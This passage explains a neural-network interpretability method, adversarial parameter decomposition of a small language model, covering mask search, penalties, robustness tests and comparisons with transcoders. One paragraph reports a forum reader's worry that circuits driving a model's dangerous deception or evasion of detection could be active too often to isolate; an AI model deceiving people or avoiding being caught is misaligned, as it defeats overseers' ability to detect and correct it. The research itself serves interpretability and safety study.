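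An error of 12 would still be large enough to affect training with random masks, but smaller effects are more of a problem. If each part added or subtracted 0.03 instead of 3, the typical random error would be 0.12, which might be too small to affect training, while the worst error would be 3.

Both parts of a pair like this are important by the standard of mechanistic faithfulness, because neither can be removed alone. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem casts doubt on most other methods for finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour. Many of these methods use random ablations, and some look for the largest set of parts that can be deleted together.

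### Searching for the worst masks

The adversarial loss is the error under the worst sources:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_b,W)\,\|\,f(x_b,W'(r))\big).$$

Here $B$ is the number of text sequences in the batch, and $W'(r)$ stands for the masked matrices. The stochastic loss has the same form, except that $r$ is random. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so VPD approximates it with projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the sources in the direction that increases the error. In training it works like this:

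1. Take the sources left over from the previous batch.
2. Combine them with the importances predicted for the new batch to get the masks.
3. Run the masked model and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
4. Compute how the divergence would change with each source, and move each source a little in the direction that increases it.
5. Reset any source below 0 to 0 and any source above 1 to 1. This is the "projected" part of the name.
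6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 once. Then run the masked model a third time to get the adversarial loss. The subcomponents and the predictor learn to reduce this loss, while the sources move once more to increase it.

The pair that adds and subtracts 3 shows how quickly this can work. Both importances are 0, so the masks equal the sources. If the masks start at 0.6 for the part that adds and 0.4 for the part that subtracts, the error is 0.6. The squared error is $9(m_1-m_2)^2$, and its derivatives at these values are 3.6 and −3.6. Moving each mask by a tenth of its derivative gives masks of 0.96 and 0.04 and an error of 2.76. The next move would take the masks to about 2.6 and −1.6, so the projection cuts them back to 1 and 0, which gives the largest possible error, 3.

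Training can then raise the importance of the part that the adversary deleted. Once that part has to stay, the adversary can delete the other part instead, so training raises the other part's importance too.

At each token position, VPD draws a number from 1 to 24, masks that many randomly chosen matrices, and leaves the others intact. This gives a similar variety of ablations to SPD's layerwise loss, but a training step takes about five runs of the network (one of the original model, one with random masks and three for the adversary) instead of 26.

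Christensen and Smith had also trained with masks set exactly to the predicted importances. Bushnaq and colleagues leave this out, so they can still use those masks as a separate check. They say this training would make reconstruction with those masks almost perfect without capturing more of the model's computation.

### How strict the adversary should be

An adversary with complete freedom would also rule out good decompositions. In a network that holds more circuits than it has neurons, each idle circuit adds a little interference to the output. The interference is positive for some circuits and negative for others, so most of it cancels. An unrestricted adversary could delete only the idle circuits whose interference is negative on the current input, and the remaining interference would add up to a large error. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to call the idle circuits unimportant, since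 the network isn't really using them.

This is the same arithmetic as in the pairs that add and subtract 0.03, but the error behaves differently across inputs. Interference changes sign from one input to the next, so masks tuned to one text do little damage on another. If two subcomponents cancel systematically, deleting only one of them does damage wherever both are marked unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to masks that work on many inputs. When they test a decomposition, the adversary starts over on each batch but must use the same source for a given subcomponent in every sequence of that batch. During training, each position in the batch has its own sources, about 1.3 billion numbers in total. These carry over from one batch to the next, and the adversary updates them only three times per batch, so it has little chance to fit them to any particular text.

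Carrying the sources over saves compute, but Bushnaq and colleagues admit that it isn't principled. Training might leave the adversary at masks where small changes no longer increase the error, even though other masks would produce a larger one. They therefore test with fresh sources and a longer search.

They justify the restriction by considering how people would use a decomposition. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, someone might delete the subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology. The same deletions then apply to every input. If they happen to match the interference on one unrelated text, the model fails on that text and works on the rest. A systematic flaw, however, could make it fail on many texts.

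It is unsettled how robust a decomposition needs to be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one is good enough if the ablations people want to make are unlikely to break it. By that standard, someone looking for rare failures would need a more robust decomposition than someone making a single edit. They also concede that the idle circuits contribute slightly to the output, so an account that omits them is only mostly faithful. A control run without the adversarial loss gave clearly worse predictions, especially when the unimportant subcomponents had masks close to zero. However, a long enough adversarial search still breaks the published decomposition.

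### The lookup-table counterexample

Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately absurd decomposition to show why unimportant parts must be removable in *any* combination. For every input $x$ in the data, the decomposition has a component $\theta_x$ that gives the correct output on $x$ when it is the network's only component. This component has an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on all other inputs. One last component equals the target weights minus all the other components, and has an importance of 0 everywhere.

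These components are just a lookup table of the data. They sum exactly to the target weights, only one is important on any input, and deleting all the others leaves the output unchanged. But one can build the table without looking inside the target model, and it explains nothing about inputs it doesn't contain.

The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 5. With 1,000 inputs, the decomposition has 1,000 components of 5 each and a last one of −4,995. The output is correct if only the component for the current input remains, but it doubles if another component of 5 also remains. This extends the earlier decomposition, which had two copies of $M$ and a filler, to one copy per input. Random masks would expose anything this crude, and the adversary is meant to catch subtler versions.

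The same requirement should let researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Let $S_1$ be the set of components that are important on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set for $x_2$. Any component that is in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so keeping it should make no difference there. The same holds the other way round, which gives

$$f\Big(x_1,\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big),\qquad f\Big(x_2,\sum_{i\in S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_2,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big).$$

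The combined set of components therefore works on both inputs, whereas the lookup table's combined set would fail on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain single prompts first, then build up to behaviours such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and eventually to the whole model. They are not sure their decomposition is robust enough for this.

The formula also doesn't guarantee a short explanation of the model. It implies that the components combined across inputs still give the right outputs, but with enough inputs those components make up the whole network. The explanation stays manageable only if the same components recur on many inputs and people can understand how they interact.

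### Separating circuits that share a subcomponent

A rank-one subcomponent can still have more than one function. In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a subcomponent did one thing when the activations pointed strongly along its read direction and something unrelated when they pointed the opposite way.

They illustrate the problem with a toy network from *Ping pong computation in superposition*. The network contains many small circuits. Its neurons form blocks, and each circuit uses a pair of blocks. Exactly one circuit runs at a time, so circuits can share blocks without interfering. The input includes a code for the active circuit's pair, which the network uses to switch off all the other blocks with a very large negative bias. The computation then bounces between the two blocks from layer to layer, hence the name.

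In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, layers 21 neurons wide hold 64 circuits, and groups of eight circuits start from, or write to, exactly the same neurons. If eight circuits write along the same direction $\mathbf{u}$, their subcomponents add up to

$$\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_1^\top+\dots+\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_8^\top=\mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{v}_1+\dots+\mathbf{v}_8)^\top,$$

which still has rank one. The merged subcomponent is important whenever any of the eight circuits runs. Only one runs at a time, so the merged subcomponent is important exactly as often as the eight separate ones put together. The importance loss is therefore the same for both:

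$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c,\qquad s^l_c=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|g^l_{b,t,c}|^p.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens per sequence. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s$ is the number of tokens in the batch on which a subcomponent is important. To break the tie, VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than this number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c\,\log_2(1+s^l_c).$$

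Without the division by $BT$, a subcomponent that is important on eight tokens has a frequency loss of $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$. Two subcomponents that are each important on a different four of those tokens have a combined frequency loss of $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$. The importance loss is 8 in both cases, so splitting the subcomponent lowers only the frequency loss.

This penalty always favours narrower parts, which could bring back feature splitting. As in SPD, the reconstruction losses are meant to prevent that. Cutting a single mechanism in half doubles its frequency penalty to about 50.7, because both halves are necessary on all eight tokens. Replacing it with specialised copies requires a filler, which the adversary can remove. Splitting reduces the total loss only if the two parts can work separately.

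Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm largely by trial and error, but they also offer an argument from description length. Writing down a subcomponent's numbers means rounding them, which causes a small error each time the subcomponent is important. To keep the total error in a batch below a fixed limit, the numbers must be more precise for subcomponents that are important more often. If the error grows with the square of the rounding, a subcomponent that is important 16 times as often needs two more bits per number. The required precision thus grows with the logarithm of how often the subcomponent is important, and multiplying it by the number of times the subcomponent is important gives the form of the penalty.

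The penalty also depends on the batch size, because it counts how often each subcomponent is used in a batch. For a frequently used subcomponent, doubling the batch size has about the same effect as adding $\beta_4$ to the importance weight $\beta_3$. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that this is the best penalty. They say that finding a general measure of the simplicity of a subcomponent's computation is still an open problem.

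### Training and settings

VPD steadily lowers the exponent $p$ in both penalties from 2 to 0.4 during training. SPD was easiest to train with $p=2$, but small values of $p$ come closer to counting the important subcomponents. An importance of 0.1 contributes only 0.01 at the start but about 0.4 at the end, so training increasingly penalizes leaving many subcomponents slightly important.

Training on the 67-million-parameter model ran for 400,000 steps, each using 64 sequences of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion tokens. That is a quarter of the number used to train the target model, but each step takes more compute because of the repeated runs and the large predictor.

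Three settings usually need the most tuning on a new model: the weight of the importance loss, the main learning rate and the adversary's learning rate. Setting the importance weight too high makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the output poorly, while setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition mainly by its error against fresh adversarial masks and by its L0, the average number of subcomponents active at a token position. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answer in advance, but researchers have to weigh one against the other, and neither shows directly whether the model uses the parts.

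The number of subcomponents matters less. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with more than needed, since the unused ones are usually easy to identify at the end. They say that up to about twice the true number works well, though their own run started with almost four times as many as it used.

### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism that spans several matrices still appears as several subcomponents, and SPD left open how to group them. VPD groups them using the description-length formula from which Braun and colleagues derived APD's losses. It applies the formula to groups instead of components and uses the number of subcomponents in a group as the group's rank. It then searches for the grouping with the lowest total description length over all token positions. A group counts as important at a position if any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01 there.

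The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time to minimize an objective. It usually picks one of the pairs whose merger gives the lowest objective value, with some randomness so that an early mistake is less likely to spoil the result. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

The condition for merging is essentially the same as in APD, so the result again depends on $\alpha$, the penalty per rank. With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that are important equally often merge when $\alpha$ is below about 6.6 if half of their uses coincide, and below about 60 if 90% do. If both are important on every token, they merge at any $\alpha$. This improves on grouping by correlation, which is undefined for subcomponents that are always important. But when one subcomponent is important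 on half of all tokens and the other on only 2%, all within that half, they merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.55. A rare subcomponent that depends on a common one will therefore usually stay separate.

The procedure also compares importances only at the same token position, so, like grouping by correlation, it can miss the link between the query and key subcomponents of an induction head. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analysis because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

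Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a later informal report published through Goodfire, compares ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together in 20 decompositions of toy models, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, comparing the importances directly scored 0.99. Rounding them to 0 or 1 first scored 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1, but only 0.76 with VPD's threshold of 0.01. The method received the correct number of groups in advance, which makes the task easier. In a separate set of artificial decompositions, where the importances carried no useful information about the groups, grouping by importance did no better than chance.

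Grouping subcomponents only after training can also make the decomposition look less sparse than it could. For example, a mechanism's two subcomponents may cancel on some input, one adding 3 to a score and the other subtracting 3. The mechanism could reasonably count as unimportant there, since removing both subcomponents leaves the score unchanged. But VPD treats the subcomponents separately during training, so the adversary can delete just one of them, and training must then mark both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this happens. They suggest that a future method could group subcomponents during training and mask each group as a whole.

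### Circuits that are always active

Like SPD, VPD can separate two mechanisms only if the model needs one without the other on some inputs. In the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, a reader argued that the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens. The reader's examples were circuits that help a deceptive character avoid getting caught or that steer a story towards a happy ending. These might be active on about one token in 10,000 during a model's initial training on text, but they would be active much more often if they drove dangerous deception after further training.

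One author replied that VPD can find parts that are active almost everywhere. In the 67-million-parameter model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent capture a general tendency to attend to the previous token, and both are active at nearly every position. He agreed that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active at every position of every text. If they are sometimes inactive, he said, separating them should lower the training loss, unless they are always active at the same times. He did not know whether training would in practice separate circuits that are active on most tokens.

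The incentive gets weaker as circuits become more common. Two independent circuits in the same matrix could have one subcomponent each, but a bad decomposition could mix them, as the split by sum and difference did in the earlier matrix example. Both mixtures would then be necessary whenever either circuit is active. The table compares the average number of important subcomponents per token.

| Share of tokens on which each circuit is active | Mixed | Separated | Saving |
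|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 47% |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.80 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.9998 | 1.98 | 1% |

At 99%, the correct decomposition still has the lower loss, but noise from the random masks and the changing adversary could easily hide a 1% difference. The target model was also trained only to predict text, so results on it cannot show how VPD would handle the kind of circuit that worried the reader.

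## How well the decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model holds up

The main test of VPD uses a small transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for the purpose. It has four pairs of attention and MLP layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and processes up to 512 tokens at a time. They trained it on about 52 billion tokens of non-copyrighted text from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources.

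About 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters form a table with one vector for each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary. The model uses this table both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score possible next tokens at the end. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only the other 28 million parameters, which make up the 24 attention and MLP matrices. In their earlier work on SPD, they suggested checking whether the token table splits into one mechanism per token, but this run could not test that.

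### How many parts the model uses

Training started with 38,912 subcomponents, divided equally between the four pairs of layers. About a quarter were still alive at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. A subcomponent counts as active at a token position if its importance there is above zero.

| Pair of layers | Alive subcomponents | Active per position | Share of alive ones active |
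|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

An average matrix therefore has 415 alive subcomponents, with eight or nine active at a time. That is very sparse for matrices whose rank can be as high as 768. It is a little surprising that the average matrix ended up with fewer subcomponents than its maximum rank, because superposition was the reason for allowing more. In the second pair of layers, the two MLP matrices have about 460 alive subcomponents between them. So these totals don't settle the earlier dispute over whether such methods can find more parts than a matrix's larger dimension.

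The decomposition does not give a shorter description of the whole model. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to describe in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 9,972 alive subcomponents take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. At a typical position, though, only 205 subcomponents are active, and describing them takes less than 0.8 million numbers, under 3% of the number in the original matrices.

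### How much of the model the important parts reproduce

If VPD has found the right parts, the model should work about as well with only the important ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The target model's loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct token.

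They removed the delta component, which holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, and then tried several kinds of mask:

| Masks | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
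| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to the importances | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The last column, "Pretraining compute recovered", gives the share of total training compute that the target model had used when its loss had fallen to the masked model's level. With only the important subcomponents, the masked model predicts text about as well as the target model did after roughly 12,000 of its 100,000 training steps.

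The losses are safer to compare than these percentages. The percentages look much worse because a model learns slowly near the end of training. This one was trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, and a loss increase of 0.01 is equivalent to undoing the last 18% of its training. But the percentages can also make the decomposition look too good, because the step size shrank during training. A run planned to stop at 12% of the compute would have reduced its step size sooner and probably finished with a loss below 2.94.

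Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure of this kind, which comes from GPT-4. Replacing a single layer's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% of the pretraining compute. VPD recovers a similar or larger share while decomposing every layer. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is weak because GPT-4 is much larger and had a different training schedule.

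The row with everything switched on shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model, leaving little of use in the delta component. The later rows are a harder test because they weaken or remove the unimportant subcomponents. If these had no effect, the loss would stay at 2.72. It rises to 2.84 when random masks leave them at about half strength on average, and to 2.94 when they are removed completely. Each one may contribute very little, but together they account for some of the model's performance.

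In the rows with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the masks also remove subcomponents that the predictor marks as partly necessary, so good results are not guaranteed there. Even so, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 worsens the result by only 0.01. The masked models generate text that mostly resembles the target model's.

The control run, which had the same settings but no adversarial loss, fell furthest behind when the source $r$ was small and little of the unimportant subcomponents remained.

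Training with random masks is poor preparation for small $r$. Each of the almost 10,000 subcomponents gets its own random source, and the average of these sources is rarely more than 0.01 from 0.5. About half of the total unimportant weight therefore remains in every draw, so training almost never tests what happens when nearly all the unimportant parts are gone. That case matters in practice because it is the one people have in mind when they explain a prediction by listing the important parts. The comparison does not show how much the adversarial loss helps against an adversary, because it gives every source the same low value instead of searching for the worst combination.

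### What a longer adversarial search finds

Bushnaq and colleagues took 128 new sequences of 512 tokens and had an optimiser choose one source for each subcomponent, shared across all 128 sequences. The table shows how much the output differed from the target model's.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

With random masks on a random selection of matrices, the divergence is about 0.24. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8 from the target, and deleting all 24 matrices gives about 67. A divergence of 25 therefore means that the masked model gives high probability to the wrong tokens and almost none to tokens that the original model predicts. After 20 steps the damage is serious, but the generated text is not complete nonsense.

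The number of steps is only a rough measure of an adversary's strength, because step size also matters. Bushnaq and colleagues advise using smaller steps when there are more of them, so that the number of steps times their size stays at about 2. The adversary used in training made only three updates per batch and reached a divergence of 0.57 by the end. The decomposition thus holds up moderately well against adversaries not much stronger than the one used in training, but breaks down against much stronger ones.

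This decomposition is not mechanistically faithful by the strict definition, because an optimiser found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal destroys the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say they wanted more robustness and think much more is achievable. They call their search method relatively primitive and suggest, as one improvement, concentrating on combinations of subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the same batch. This makes sense because explanations of single inputs can only add up to an explanation of the whole model if those combinations work.

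### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, however, because an unrestricted adversary could exploit the harmless interference from idle circuits, as in their toy case. To see how much of the damage in the table such interference could explain, suppose that each of the roughly 9,800 alive subcomponents that are idle at a typical position randomly raises or lowers the correct token's score by 0.001. Together they would typically shift the score by about 0.1, which hardly matters. An adversary that could choose masks for this position alone would keep only the ones that lower the score, reducing it by about 4.9, enough to cut the token's odds by a factor of more than 100.

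But the adversary in this test had to use the same sources in all 128 sequences. If interference is independent across sequences, a subcomponent that lowers the score in one raises it in another, and the best shared choice of sources lowers the score by only about 0.34 on average. Interference like this can't easily produce a divergence of 25 or 40.

Real interference could be worse than in this calculation because the model has several layers. A disturbance in an early layer may push activations in directions that were absent from the original run, and later subcomponents that VPD marked as unimportant could then respond to those directions and amplify the error. Even so, the results suggest that the decomposition has some systematic flaws that hold across many texts, which is the kind that restricting the adversary should expose. One could check this by applying the masks found on one batch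 to new text. They should do about as much harm there as before if they exploit systematic flaws, but little if they exploit interference in particular texts.

There is some direct evidence that trained language models carry this kind of interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a single pair of layers. They multiplied its matrices to find how strongly each unit directly affects every other one. The units were tokens, positions, transcoder latents and the scores of possible next tokens, which gave about 331 million connections. In one example, the model has read "ACETYLCHOLINE" up to "IN" and correctly predicts "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to a next-token score raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection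 does little harm because other paths through the model outweigh it.

This example also suggests how an adversary might break a decomposition. If the adversary removed only the paths that keep the model from predicting "utions", a connection that normally has almost no effect could determine the prediction.

Turner and colleagues then deleted connections, starting with those that affected the model's output least. Deleting 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Nearly all of the most influential connections improved the model's predictions. In the middle range, helpful and harmful connections were mixed together, and there was no clear gap between those that had an effect and those that didn't. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the parts that APD and VPD find. Because they deleted the weakest connections first and did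 not look for the worst combination, the small increases in loss can't be compared with VPD's adversarial results.

These findings support Bushnaq and colleagues' view that a trained transformer contains many connections that should not count as mechanisms, so a complete account of its weights would include a lot of noise. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed how easily adversarial inputs could fool them, although those attacks changed inputs rather than masks. But the findings on the decomposition also make it harder to separate important parts from unimportant ones, a problem Bushnaq and colleagues recognise. They suggest that a future predictor could rank subcomponents by importance, so that researchers could choose between a short, rough description of a prediction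 and a longer, more accurate one.

The paper's practical standard, which considers only the ablations people actually make, relies on harmful combinations being extremely rare. Someone who chooses edits by hand would probably never hit one. The standard is less reassuring when software chooses the ablations. A program that searches for the smallest set of parts behind some output also optimises over masks, and it may find a rare harmful combination because it happens to give the desired output. For such uses, the result after 160 steps seems at least as relevant as the one after 20.

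### VPD and transcoders

Even an imperfect decomposition may be better than the alternatives. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders that they trained on the same model. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with an average of 8 to 64 active at a time. The comparison covers only the MLP layers. The researchers replaced all four with the sparse versions and measured how much the loss increased.

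The difficulty is deciding what to count as one active part. An MLP layer has two matrices, so VPD needs subcomponents from both to do what one transcoder latent does alone. A cross-layer latent, on the other hand, can write to several layers at once. The three kinds of part also differ in size. A latent of a per-layer transcoder takes 1,536 numbers in this model, while an MLP subcomponent takes 3,840, as does a cross-layer latent that writes to all four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways:

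- the active parts per transcoder or per weight matrix
- the active parts that it takes to reconstruct one MLP layer's output
- the total number of parameters in the active parts

VPD did best on all three. With the same number of active parts or parameters, it increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder.

However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, including details that don't affect the final prediction, while VPD was trained to reproduce the final prediction, which is much closer to what the comparison measures. So Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence at the model's output, as VPD does.

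This raised another question. When transcoders replace all four MLP layers, small errors in the early ones change the inputs to the later ones. One can let these errors pass through the model, or give each transcoder the input it would have received in the original model. One can also replace just one layer at a time. A transcoder that accurately copied its layer would do about equally well in all three tests. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders:

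| How they trained the transcoders | Tested in the same way | Tested in a different way |
|---|---|---|
| Errors pass through | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Original inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |

VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests. Transcoders can match or beat this when tested the way they were trained. For example, transcoders trained on the original inputs with 16 active latents increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with VPD's 0.42. VPD's original lead must therefore have come at least partly from the training goal.

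The poor results in the right-hand column also support VPD. A transcoder trained on inputs that contain errors from earlier transcoders learns to correct those errors. It still applies these corrections when its input is clean, which the original MLP layer does not do. Cross-layer transcoders had the same weakness. A masked VPD model keeps the original architecture and uses only pieces of the original weights, so it has less opportunity to learn a different computation.

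I would not attribute all of VPD's stability to that, though. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, VPD trains with random subsets of the matrices masked, so its training already includes conditions much like those in all three tests. Each transcoder was trained under only one of those conditions. A transcoder trained on a random mixture of the three would be a fairer comparison, and might be stable too. The transcoders were also trained on 500 million tokens, compared with about 13 billion for VPD.

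### Do the parts respond to recognisable things?

A part is easier to study if the inputs on which it is active have something in common. Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test to check whether this was true of the subcomponents. They gave a language model several text examples on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. They chose intruders from examples with a similar density of activity, so that the judging model could not find them just by counting active tokens.

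The result depends on what "active" means. One can measure how strongly a subcomponent responds by multiplying the length of its write direction by the amount of its read direction in the activation:

$$a_c=\|\mathbf{u}_c\|\,(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Bushnaq and colleagues used causal importance for the intruder test, rather than how strongly subcomponents respond, because superposition makes many subcomponents respond on inputs where they have no effect on the prediction.

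VPD's subcomponents scored much lower when the researchers counted every importance above zero than when they counted only those above 0.1. With the higher threshold, the subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final prediction. The researchers justify the threshold by noting that deleting everything with an importance of 0.1 or less raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

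That argument is reasonable, but it means the tests describe slightly different sets of parts. The count of 205 active subcomponents includes the weak, less coherent uses that the better intruder scores leave out. A high score shows that a person or a model can recognise *when* a subcomponent matters, but it doesn't show what the subcomponent does or that the network would break without it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, write short labels for the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, based on up to 30 examples each. The labels can miss simple patterns. For example, two query subcomponents in the second attention layer tend to be active just after the first token of a text, but the labelling procedure seems to have missed this.

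### Adding capacity does not add parts

VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when it had more available, which suggests that it doesn't split features as transcoders do. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, one, two and four times the original number, or about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive each time, and the sparsity and reconstruction error stayed about the same. Transcoders used nearly all of their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

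The run with the original number is the same decomposition that has 9,972 alive subcomponents by the earlier count. The counts differ because they define "alive" differently. The earlier count includes every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million, while this one includes those that activate at least once per million tokens. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.001 on 1% of tokens has an average of ten in a million, so it passes the first test. It would fail the second if activating required an importance above, say, 0.1. Some minimum of this kind probably explains the lower number. Importances can't exceed 1, so if any value above zero counted as activating, every subcomponent that passed the first test would also pass the second. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the average because many subcomponents have tiny importances that mean nothing.

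The flat count is good evidence that VPD avoids the problem of dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories. But the four runs used the same loss weights, which also affect the number of parts. In their advice on training, they say that a low weight on the frequency loss tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. Researchers therefore still choose how finely to split the model, but through the loss weights instead of the dictionary size.

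They also looked for splitting directly, by comparing the write directions of parts in smaller and larger decompositions. Two parts matched if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. For per-layer transcoders, 57% of the latents in the version with 4,000 had more than one match in the version with 32,000, which suggests that each of these latents had split into several. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

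This comparison is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match at all will also have few double matches. VPD's subcomponents differ a lot from one run to the next, so missing matches could account for much of the low figure.

### Different runs find different parts

To measure these differences, Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds. They matched every part in one run to the most similar part in another, then averaged the cosine similarities between the matched parts.

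| Parts compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final prediction | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final prediction | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
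| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |

Before training, the similarity between VPD runs is about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the trained runs agree far more than chance. But an average of 0.28 is low for parts that are supposed to belong to the network itself. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their write directions times that of their read directions, so two subcomponents score high only if both directions match well. The average also doesn't show whether, for example, a quarter of the subcomponents are nearly identical in every run and the rest are unrelated, or nearly all of them match loosely.

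Some disagreement between runs is harmless because different subcomponents can add up to the same mechanism. In SPD's toy model with an identity matrix, many different pairs did so, and different runs could pick different pairs. If that were the main reason for the disagreement here, grouping the subcomponents should have made the runs much more similar, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The increase may be small because the groups were poor, though, since nobody tuned the grouping procedure carefully.

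Separate runs of transcoders trained on each layer's output agree much better, probably because every run has to reproduce the same activations. VPD has to match only the final prediction, so its internal activations can vary more. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a loss for the internal activations, the error on them fell from 0.41 to 0.33. They do not normally use this loss, because a perfect copy of the activations would also reproduce interference that has no effect on the prediction.

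Stochastic and Adversarial Parameter Decomposition leaves open how much weight to give these similarities. It suggests that neural networks may be so redundant that a range of decompositions could be equally faithful, with no single correct list of mechanisms. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct, since transcoders can agree with each other and still compute something that the original layer does not. But judging by the adversarial results, none of these runs has met the strict definition, so it is too early to blame the disagreement on the network. Imperfect training could equally be the cause. Comparing what the parts do would be more informative. One could delete the subcomponents that matter for some topic in each of two runs and see whether the two edited models fail on the same text.

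## What the parts revealed about attention, circuits and editing

Bushnaq and colleagues also examined what some of the parts do. They began with attention, where one subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer.

The researchers concentrated on the second of the model's four attention layers, called layer 1 in the paper because the layers are numbered from zero. It has six heads. VPD found 15 alive subcomponents in the layer's query matrix, 48 in its key matrix, 226 in its value matrix and 97 in its output matrix. None of the query or key subcomponents lies entirely within one head. On its own, this is weak evidence that heads share computations, since a subcomponent could have weights in a head without doing anything useful there.

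### An attention score as a sum over pairs

Since VPD writes the query and key matrices as sums of subcomponents, the dot product that sets a head's attention becomes a sum over pairs, with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in each. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the activation at the current position and $\mathbf{x}_s$ the activation at an earlier one. In head $h$, the score is

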